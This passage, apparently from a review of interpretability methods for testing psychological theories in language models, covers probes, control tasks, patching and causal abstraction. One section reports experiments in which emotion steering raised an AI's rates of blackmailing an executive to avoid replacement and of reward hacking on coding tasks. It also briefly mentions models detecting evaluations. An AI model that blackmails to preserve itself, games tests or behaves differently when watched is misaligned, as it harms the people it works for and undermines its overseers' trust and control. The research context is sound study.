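Appraisals such as pleasantness apply to almost every emotion. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) tested a theory about the causes of one emotion, the jealousy people feel when someone outperforms them. According to the theory, the other person's superiority triggers the jealousy, and its intensity depends on how much the activity matters to the jealous person's sense of self. For example, a player who has dreamed of becoming the team's star pitcher should be more jealous of the teammate who gets the role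 than a player who joined for course credit would be.

Shou and Guan also included a placebo factor, whether the event happened on a Tuesday or a Thursday, which should make no difference according to the theory. If the weekday had seemed to cause jealousy too, the method would probably find an effect for any factor the researchers chose.

They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 200 pairs of short stories for each factor. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer either sounds like a professional or also does badly. The average difference between the hidden states for such pairs gave a direction for superiority. After removing the overlap between the factors' directions, the researchers used them to score a new set of stories, and fitted this equation at each of the middle and late layers:

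jealousy = b₁ × superiority + b₂ × relevance + b₃ × weekday + constant

They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In all of them, superiority and relevance had strong positive weights, while the weight for the weekday stayed near zero. The weight for relevance grew relative to that for superiority in the later layers, and by the end it was larger or nearly as large. In steering tests, adding the superiority or relevance direction raised the models' jealousy ratings and subtracting it lowered them, while the weekday direction had little effect.

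Shou and Guan interpret this as evidence that superiority acts as a trigger and relevance as an amplifier. But the equation cannot test that idea, because it only adds the factors together. The researchers' own rule for how jealous each story should be shows the problem:

| | The activity matters to the person | It does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| The other person does better | 5 | 2 |
| The other person does no better | 1 | 1 |

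Relevance adds three points when the other person does better and nothing otherwise. An equation without this interaction would still explain 79% of the variation in these scores if the four kinds of story were equally common. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that superiority triggers the emotion and relevance amplifies it. A better test would add a term for superiority multiplied by relevance and check whether the fit improved.

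The weights do not clearly match the theory either. Under the rule, superiority adds 2.5 points on average and relevance adds 1.5, so superiority should have the larger weight. In the last layers, relevance often overtook superiority. In the Llama and Gemma models, relevance had the larger weight from the start, which we would not expect if the trigger came first.

Generated stories let a researcher change one factor and keep almost everything else the same. But Gemini wrote the stories to fit the theory's factors, and the jealousy scores also came from the theory. No human participants rated how jealous the stories would make them. The stories also state the factors bluntly, for example by calling the role of star pitcher the narrator's "biggest dream". As in Tak and colleagues' study, the researchers filtered out items that the model did not judge as intended. The results are good evidence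 that models can distinguish the theory's two causes of jealousy and use them in a judgement, but not that models represent jealousy as people experience it.

The placebo was also a weak test. Neither weekday is emotional, so the comparison cannot rule out that the other two directions partly capture how unpleasant a story is. A stricter placebo would vary something upsetting but irrelevant to jealousy, such as whether the narrator had lost a wallet that morning.

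### What happens when researchers steer emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues used their emotion vectors to test whether emotion representations affect Claude's choices. They asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower.

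The researchers then added an emotion vector while the model read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, enough for an activity to win about 77% of its comparisons with a previously equal one. Adding "hostile" lowered the scores by 303 points, so an activity would win only about 15% of such comparisons.

They also tested behaviour that developers try to prevent. In one scenario, Claude is a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. The researchers measured how often it resorted to blackmail, using an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. In another experiment, they gave the model coding tasks with impossible requirements and measured reward hacking, which means passing the tests without properly solving the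 problem. The table gives the rates for one blackmail scenario and one coding task, where the strength of steering was 5% of the typical size of a hidden state:

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. On the task in the table, the model's writing showed no clear sign of the added desperation, so a person reading its reasoning might not have noticed anything unusual.

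Pleasantness fits the results for preferences well, but the circumplex does not explain the results for blackmail. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, although one is pleasant and the other unpleasant. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and tense, yet reducing desperation made blackmail less common, while reducing nervousness made it more common and led the model to express fewer moral reservations. Steering slightly towards anger increased blackmail, but steering strongly towards it made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which gave up its leverage.

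An appraisal theorist might attribute the effect of desperation to a judgement that the stakes are high and few options remain, but Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure such judgements. The "desperate" vector also came from stories about desperate characters, so it may carry information about what such people do, including taking drastic action. Adding the vector could make blackmail more likely for that reason alone.

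### An emotion concept or an emotional state?

A novelist can write convincingly about a grieving widow without grieving. The novelist uses an emotion concept, which includes knowledge of when people feel grief and how they behave. An emotional state, by contrast, is a condition that someone is actually in. In people, it usually lasts a while and affects the body, attention and decisions.

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret their vectors as emotion concepts. They use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that depends on these concepts and resembles that of a person influenced by an emotion. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. The same vectors became active for the user, the assistant and fictional characters, depending on whose emotion was relevant to the next words. The model had separate directions for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker, but the researchers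 found none reserved for Claude.

They also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a speaker had an emotion but sometimes hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. They found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's neural activity.

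This negative result may mean less for a language model than for a person, because a model could keep track of a mood by attending to earlier tokens, without representing it continuously. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether that difference matters.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) criticises the term "functional emotions" on neuroscientific grounds. In people, the same emotion can involve different patterns of brain activity, so a model that represents each emotion with a single consistent pattern differs from people in this respect. The paper also argues that emotions in living things reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's representations affect its output without this reorganisation.

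The first objection depends partly on the method. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over about 1,200 stories to obtain each vector, which produces one pattern per emotion no matter how much the stories vary. Comparing the hidden states for separate stories would show how consistent the patterns are.

To test the second objection, researchers could let a model fail repeatedly at a coding task, then offer it an unrelated choice between a safe bet and a risky one. If the failures had put the model in something like an emotional state, they should affect its choice of bet as well as its code. The researchers could then block attention from the bet to the failed attempts to find out whether the effect depended on it.

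## When does a match come from the method, the tokens or the text?

Sofroniew and colleagues' probe for a lasting emotional state in Claude had probably learned quirks of the dialogues used to train it. Tests of any psychological theory run a similar risk, because a human-like pattern can come from the probe, the prompts, the statistics of text or the researchers' choice of what to report. Researchers can use a control to check for each of these causes.

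### Can a probe learn the answer by itself?

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Cacioli's probe for the size of a number had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, which amounts to 26 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Such equations almost always have an exact solution, whatever the labels are. The same thing happens with two items and three weights:

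| Item | Hidden state | Real label | Shuffled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 2) | 5 | 9 |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | 9 | 5 |

The weights (5, 9, 0) and (3, 8, 1) both give the real labels exactly, and (9, 5, 0) gives the shuffled labels just as well. A perfect fit to the training items is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain the property.

Researchers usually test a probe on new items, but this may not be enough if the new items contain the same words. A probe for parts of speech could learn from one sentence that "cat" is a noun and apply this to every other sentence that contains it, even if the hidden state only identified the word.

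To measure this kind of memorising, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. They trained the same kind of probe on the random tags and subtracted its accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones. They called the difference selectivity. The table shows their results for ELMo, an early language model:

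| Probe | Accuracy on real parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise nearly any set of tags. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0), so which layer looks best depends on the measure. The choice of measure therefore matters for any theory that predicts the order in which properties should appear across the layers.

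*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. If hidden states identify words very clearly, random tags are easy to learn, and low selectivity may come from the hidden states rather than the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

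### Does an untrained network give the same result?

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on language models has the same problem. They gave film reviews to a version of BERT whose weights were all random, and a simple probe could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

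The probe could do this because even a random network preserves a lot of information about its input. It turns "brilliant" and "terrible" into different vectors, and the probe can learn which vectors tend to occur in positive reviews. Comparing a trained model with guessing is therefore too easy a test. Méloux and colleagues instead compare it with many randomised copies of itself:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

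If 3 of 100 random copies matched the trained model, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 copies can be enough for a result below the usual 5% threshold.

The researchers used 100 random copies for each of three properties. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of trained BERT did better than guessing, but none was reliably better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were reliably better than the copies. For the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers randomised the layers of Pythia-160M but kept its trained word embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but much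 of the information about location was already in the embeddings.

Randomising all of a model's weights tests whether training produced the pattern. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the trained layers add anything to what single words already carry. Both questions matter for psychological theories. If static word embeddings already arranged emotions by pleasantness and arousal, the arrangement would still come from human writing, but finding it in a model's middle layers would be weak evidence that the model works out a character's emotion as it reads a story.

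Sparse autoencoders need the same control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They had a Llama model describe what activated each feature, then tested whether the description could be used to identify the tokens that activated it. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions scored relatively low in smaller models.

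In later layers, however, the trained models' features tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, while the randomised models' features mostly responded to one token or a few. A feature can therefore have a clear description without being something the model learned. Demircan and colleagues' feature for prediction errors was the best match among many, so it would be useful to run the same search on a randomised Llama. A random network might also contain features that track reward, since the prompts list the points won in each round, but it could not reproduce their finding that removing the feature made the model play worse.

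### Does the model use what the probe finds?

To find out whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, researchers have to change that state. Because almost any large change can disrupt the model, they compare the effect with that of same-sized changes in random directions, as Cacioli did when moving hidden states along a number line.

Random directions are a fairly weak control, though. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and any particular direction is about 1/64, so a push in a random direction moves the hidden state very little along any particular direction the model uses. A better comparison is a direction that represents some other real property, such as the weekday in Shou and Guan's study of jealousy. Ideally, that property should affect the hidden states about as much as the one under test.

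Patching can also create an effect that does not exist in the normal model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of the whole hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first differs between two prompts, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second can change the answer, but it is normally 0 for both prompts.

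| Hidden state | First number | Second number | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 0 | |
| Prompt B | −1 | 0 | |
| B with A's first number | 1 | 0 | None |
| B with A's second number | −1 | 0 | None |
| B patched from A along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | Changes |

A lies at 0.71 along the diagonal between the two axes, and B lies at −0.71. Moving B to A's position on this diagonal adds 1 to both of B's numbers, and the second number then changes the answer. The move has switched on a pathway that is normally dormant, so the researchers only seem to have found a variable that the model uses.

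Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in two tasks. In one, the model had to work out who receives something in a sentence. A direction in one feed-forward network seemed to carry the position of a name, even though earlier research had found that this network contributed almost nothing to the answer. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests, so they do not reject the method. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that some explanations most researchers would accept also meet this definition of an illusion, because a real representation may partly overlap with directions that later components ignore. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

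The danger is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction has the desired effect. It is smaller when they patch a whole hidden state, as in many of the studies of judgement and emotion. After finding a direction by search, researchers can patch its parts separately and check whether removing the whole direction harms the model's normal performance.

### Could the same test confirm any algorithm?

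Many psychological theories describe a series of steps, which researchers can write as an algorithm. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a model carries out a given algorithm. Suppose a model completes "Ann and Bob met. Bob gave the book to" with "Ann". One possible algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

To test this, researchers take a sentence in which Ann is the giver, find the part of the hidden state that seems to carry "first", and insert it into the hidden state for the sentence about Bob. If the model follows the algorithm, it should now answer "Bob". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of these swaps that give the predicted answer.

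The intermediate result is unlikely to occupy a separate set of numbers in the hidden state. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the hidden state into new coordinates, and make the swap in those coordinates. Most alignment maps are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them to be.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, if there is no limit on the map between the algorithm's variables and the network's hidden states. The proof's main other assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information in the input and can lead to every possible output. The map can then compute the intermediate result from the input and select a hidden state that produces the required answer.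 A perfect score may therefore reflect computation in the map rather than in the model.

The researchers found that this could happen in practice. They tested an algorithm like the one for Ann and Bob on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task, but with a flexible map, accuracy was 100% even for untrained models. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to master the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps followed the model's performance more closely. In a separate test, accuracy was low when the sentences contained names absent from the map's training data.

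Defenders of causal abstraction accept the proof but dispute its importance. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems trivially carry out computations. They agree that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because researchers can use the map to control its output. But they say a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a child uses a general method to judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, the method should work for arrows as well as faces. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models behaved on new versions of a task. By this standard, a map that fits the old names but fails on new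 ones is a poor explanation.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia-1B for an absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The model does not follow this rule, since it correctly uses "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". But the researchers trained a linear map through which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb's number. The map had joined a direction that distinguishes gender to an unrelated direction that controls verb number.

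The same problem can affect a plausible theory. When adding 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens, and researchers had proposed that models do the same. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a linear map to switch off this supposed carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. After they removed two random dimensions, it averaged 99.12%. About 45% of random two-digit sums involve carrying, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model needed the removed variable to carry. The test is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

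### Could the pattern come from the prompt?

The gap that Cacioli found between 9 and 10 may only reflect the change from one digit to two. The order of a prompt can also create or hide a human-like pattern. For example, suppose a researcher testing the fan effect shuffles 26 facts about people into a list. An average of 12.5 sentences come between the last mention of a person with one fact and the question, compared with 5.75 for a person with three facts. A model that gives more weight to recent text would treat the two people differently even if their facts did not interfere with each other. The researcher could prevent this by fixing the position of each person's last mention.

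Position can also inflate a probe's score. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained probes to predict when patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

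Researchers can change the format while keeping the meaning, for example by writing "nine" instead of "9". They can also remove the meaning while keeping the format, as AlQuabeh and colleagues did when they replaced numbers with random letters. A pattern that remains after the first change but disappears after the second is unlikely to come from the format.

### Has the model read about the experiment?

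Psychology textbooks and articles often describe famous experiments along with their results. A model trained on a description of Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring experiment could repeat the published estimates even if the anchor had no other effect on it.

New items, such as Valencia-Clavijo's questions about other groups of countries, are the obvious control. They prevent a model from repeating the exact figures, but it might still recognise the design and produce the well-known effect. A stricter test would use conditions in which the theory predicts no effect or the opposite effect. Researchers could also compare the original items with rewritten ones of similar difficulty. If the effect were much larger for the originals, memory would be a likely reason. For models with public training data, such as Pythia, researchers can search the data for the items.

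### Does the lens distort what it reads?

The logit lens can mislead because it applies the model's final step to a middle layer, where the numbers may not yet mean what they mean at the last layer. Suppose that the final step takes support for "mammal" from the first number in the hidden state and support for "fish" from the second. Suppose also that, at a middle layer, the second number is 3 too high for every input, and that a later layer corrects this. If the hidden state for the whale at the middle layer is (1, 2), the lens favours "fish", but without the extra 3 the state would be (1, −1), which favours "mammal". A tuned lens can learn to subtract the 3.

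Researchers can also remove a constant bias by comparing items that have the same correct answer. "Mammal" is correct for both a whale and a cow, so a bias towards "fish" lowers the log-odds of the correct answer equally for both, and the difference between them stays the same. Comparing the whale with a salmon does not cancel the bias, because "fish" is the correct answer for the salmon.

The tuned lens can also mislead. It is trained to match the model's final output, so it may make an early clue that merely correlates with the answer look like an early decision. Running both lenses is therefore a useful check. If they disagree, as they did for one set of brain responses to reading, researchers need to intervene at the layer in question before they can say what the model had determined by that point.

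### How many results did the researchers choose from?

The salmon's apparent reaction came from testing many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests. Searching through a model's layers can also produce false positives, and it makes a chance result look larger. Suppose a researcher compares human ratings of 45 emotions with a measurement from each of 40 layers, and there is no real relationship. If the layers were independent, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.35 (somewhat less in a real model), which would look respectable if reported without the others.

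To correct for this, the researcher can shuffle the ratings, search all the layers again, and record the strongest correlation. Repeating this many times shows how strong a correlation the search tends to find by chance. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the layer using half of the emotions and report the correlation for the other half.

Choosing the best model causes a similar problem, and a result from one model may not carry over to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, using nine versions of each size with different random starting weights. The heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied considerably more than their timing, even between versions of the same size. A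 psychological prediction that succeeds at layer 12 of one model may therefore fail at layer 12 of another. A prediction about the order of two events across the layers would be easier to test on several models.

The table lists the control for each source of a false match:

| Source of a false match | Control | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learns the labels | New items and random labels | The hidden states help predict the real property |
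| Single words already carry the pattern | Word embeddings and untrained networks | The trained layers add something |
| The model does not use the information | Interventions in the chosen direction and in comparison directions | Changing this information has a specific effect |
| Patching or mapping creates the effect | Removal, untrained networks and new cases | The effect depends on what the model learned and extends to new cases |
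| The format creates the pattern | The same meaning in another format | The pattern does not depend on that format |
| The model has read about the experiment | New items with unfamiliar predictions | The model is not just repeating a known result |
| The lens distorts the middle layers | A second lens and items with the same answer | The timing does not depend on one lens |
| Researchers report the best of many results | The same search on shuffled data, then new models | The result is better than searching alone would produce |

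## What does a human-like result leave undecided?

Even if a human-like pattern in a language model survives all of these controls, it doesn't prove that the theory that predicts it is true of the model, because something else could produce the same pattern. Similarly, a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed the street. Concluding that a theory is true because its prediction came true is a fallacy called affirming the consequent.

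Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine a version of this argument in research that uses neural networks as models of the brain. Researchers in that field often reason that if a network correlates with human data, it does what humans do. The argument looks valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes the premise, which implies that a network that doesn't do what humans do can't correlate with human data. Yet image classifiers that match human data on ordinary photographs may label a panda as a gibbon after changes to the pixels that people cannot see. Researchers then try to make the network more human-like rather than conclude that the earlier match was unreal. Guest and Martin argue that a good fit is necessary but not sufficient. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive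 models in human research*, similarly warns against treating agreement with human responses as proof of a shared mechanism.

### How much should a match count?

A match can still be good evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the match would be if the theory were false:

probability of the theory after a match = (prior × a) / (prior × a + (1 − prior) × b)

Here the prior is the probability of the theory before the test, a is the chance of a match if the theory is true, and b is the chance of a match if a rival is true. Suppose that the prior is 0.2 and a is 0.9:

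| Chance of a match under the rival | Probability of the theory after a match | Probability of the theory after a failed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

A human-like result provides little evidence for a theory over a rival that also predicts it. The recall version of the fan effect has this problem, because a perfect predictor with no interference would produce the same pattern as ACT-R. About 19 independent matches of this kind would provide as much evidence as one match that the rival makes unlikely, and matches in 19 layers of the same model would not be independent.

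The calculation assumes that either the theory or the rival is true. But the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of, and the researcher can't assign it a number. A specific prediction, such as the one about which layer measures would work best when people chose between two cities, reduces this problem because fewer unknown explanations would produce the same result.

### One function, several mechanisms

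Even when a model clearly performs some function that people perform, it may do so by another mechanism. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisability.

Suppose two people are multiplying numbers by 5. For 18 × 5, one adds 10 × 5 and 8 × 5. The other halves 18 and multiplies by 10. Both get 90, and their answers will always agree, so a psychologist would have to look at what each person finds hard to tell the methods apart. The person who halves should be slower with odd numbers like 17, which are awkward to halve.

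Suppose that a language model is less confident when it multiplies odd numbers by 5 than when it multiplies even ones. That fits a strategy of halving the number and multiplying by 10, since odd numbers are harder to halve. But the answers for odd numbers also end in 5, and numbers ending in 0 are probably more common in text, so the difference in confidence could come from how often the model saw such numbers in training. A pattern of difficulty narrows down the possible mechanisms more than correct answers do, but several can still fit it.

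In Marr's terms, the answers a person or model gives are evidence about the computational level. They don't settle how the person or model reaches those answers, which is a question about the algorithmic level. Evidence about the implementation doesn't settle it either. If removing some attention heads stops a model from recalling a list, those heads matter for recall, but they could be using position, as in the route that resembles the CMR theory of memory, or labels copied from the preceding words.

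A human-like result may also have no single mechanism behind it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes models as using many mechanisms in parallel, from memorised fragments to general methods. A psychological theory could be right about one of these and wrong about the rest.

### What does a name add?

Researchers often name part of a model after the human state or ability it resembles, or at least describe it in those terms. The name can imply much more than the experiment tested:

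| Term | What researchers found in models | What the term also suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Jealousy | Two factors in a story raised the models' jealousy ratings | A feeling, and resentment of the other person |
| Episodic memory | Some attention heads favoured the neighbours of a repeated word | Recollection of events from one's own past |
| Dopamine neurons | Some numbers in a hidden state tracked changes in the chance of success | A signal that teaches the learner which actions to repeat |

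A measure has construct validity if it measures what its name implies. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, question whether probes for "belief" meet this standard. Researchers typically train such a probe on a model's hidden states for sentences labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". An early probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, so it had not found truth in general. Later probes did better, but experts believe most true sentences, so the same labels would suit a probe for truth or a probe for expert belief. Popular misconceptions could help separate truth from common opinion, but separating it from expert opinion is harder because researchers usually rely on experts for the labels.

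People can also act on a claim without believing it. A lawyer may treat a client as innocent in court while privately doubting it. Philosophers call this acceptance, and Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to tell it from belief. Beliefs should respond to evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Researchers could therefore vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see which changes the probe's output, although Friedman and Duede say designing suitable data would be a research project in itself.

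Beckmann and Queloz illustrate a stricter standard with the Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was sensitive, since it responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It was also specific, since it reached its strongest activity only for that bridge and not for bridges or famous landmarks in general. Finally, it affected what the model did. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

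By this standard, the study of jealousy still needs a better test of specificity, such as checking whether the same directions change ratings of sadness or disappointment just as much.

### Cognitive phantoms

Almost anything that can answer a personality questionnaire will get a score. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) examined whether such scores mean the same thing in models as in people.

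Psychologists can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so they infer it from answers that tend to go together. For instance, people who say they usually make the first move in social situations also tend to say they make friends as soon as they arrive in a new place. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for groups of questions whose answers are correlated in this way.

Peereboom and colleagues gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4). One questionnaire has 60 items on six traits, including extraversion and honesty-humility. The other has 42 items on four "dark" traits, including sadistic cruelty.

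In the human sample, the 60 items mostly formed sensible groups, but the analysis found seven groups instead of six, and the fit with the published structure was only mediocre. In GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4, the groups were largely arbitrary. The first group in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, for which agreement counts against the trait. A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content might explain this. In both models, the answers about dark traits had too little in common for factor analysis to make sense. The newer GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items every time, so the researchers couldn't analyse its structure.

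The average scores alone might have looked alarming, because GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty. But its dark-trait scores rose with its honesty-humility scores, with correlations of about 0.4, whereas in people these correlations were negative, between −0.33 and −0.57. In the older GPT-4 they were about −0.2. A researcher who checked only the direction of the correlations might have concluded that the questionnaires were valid for GPT-4, even though its answers did not form sensible groups.

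These results do not rule out that models have traits. Peereboom and colleagues treated each model's answers as coming from a population of people, and they acknowledge that a model may be more like one individual. If one person filled in the same questionnaire 400 times, the answers might vary mostly by chance, and the usual groups might not appear even if the person had a stable personality. The study also covered only two questionnaires and three models, all now old.

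Anthropic's *Persona vectors* later described patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), this work found directions for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and these directions could produce the corresponding behaviour. The "evil" direction could be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which a personality questionnaire would not normally group together.

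These findings are compatible with the questionnaire study. They show that some internal directions control behaviour that we would describe with a trait word, while the questionnaire study tested whether the traits have the same structure as in people. Researchers could connect the two by finding a direction for extraversion and strengthening it. If the model has the human trait, its answers to the ten extraversion items should move together, and its answers to the other 50 items should change much less.

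### The opposite mistake

Researchers can also dismiss a real ability because a model doesn't exercise it the way people do. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways of making this mistake.

A model can fail a test without lacking the ability being tested. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models on agreement in difficult nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples of the task. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The examples may have taught the models something new, but the human participants had training too.

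Looking inside a model can reveal an ability that doesn't show in its behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic we use for hours on a clock. It had formed a general method while its memorised answers were still interfering with its performance on new problems. A researcher could blame almost any failure on interference, so this explanation is convincing only if the researcher can name the interfering factor and show that performance improves without it.

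The other way is to insist that a model has an ability only if it uses the human method, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism". A model that had memorised a huge table of sums could not really add, because it would fail on new ones, but a model with a general method could, even if no person used that method. So if a model compares numbers digit by digit, the theory of a mental number line may be wrong about that model, but the model may still compare numbers well.

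Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to begin with human abilities, provided they treat these as "an initial search template" and are willing to revise it. They also warn that studies of models' internals can encourage researchers to see human structure that isn't there, because researchers can often decode a feature that contributes little to what the model does.

### Lessons from ape-language research

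*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1960s and 1970s, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The anecdote was impressive, but the researchers had no estimate of how often apt combinations would occur by chance.

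The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's well-known 16-sign "sentence" was a string of requests for an orange, with the same few signs repeated in no grammatical order. Nim could have produced it simply by signing until the food arrived.

Most researchers who test psychological theories on models have an advantage over the ape researchers because they start with a definite prediction, but they still face some of the same dangers. Reporting only the attention head with the most human-like curve is a bit like reporting only Washoe's best signs. If researchers use stories written to fit a theory's factors, the wording may prompt the expected answer, as Nim's trainers did.

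Summerfield and colleagues also criticise mentalistic language that goes beyond the results. Some models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and researchers described this as the models knowing when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues object that an image classifier can distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Their objection is to what this experiment could establish, and other experiments might provide better evidence that a model detects its own evaluation.

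Such language can also mislead people outside the field. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) group 21 concerns about treating AI systems as human-like into five kinds: epistemic, affective, normative, those about human agency, and those about society and its institutions. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. Experts do this too, and may choose words that presuppose the understanding in dispute. Freire and colleagues want separate evidence for each capacity attributed to an AI system, though they don't think every psychological description is wrong.

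### Why start with human psychology?

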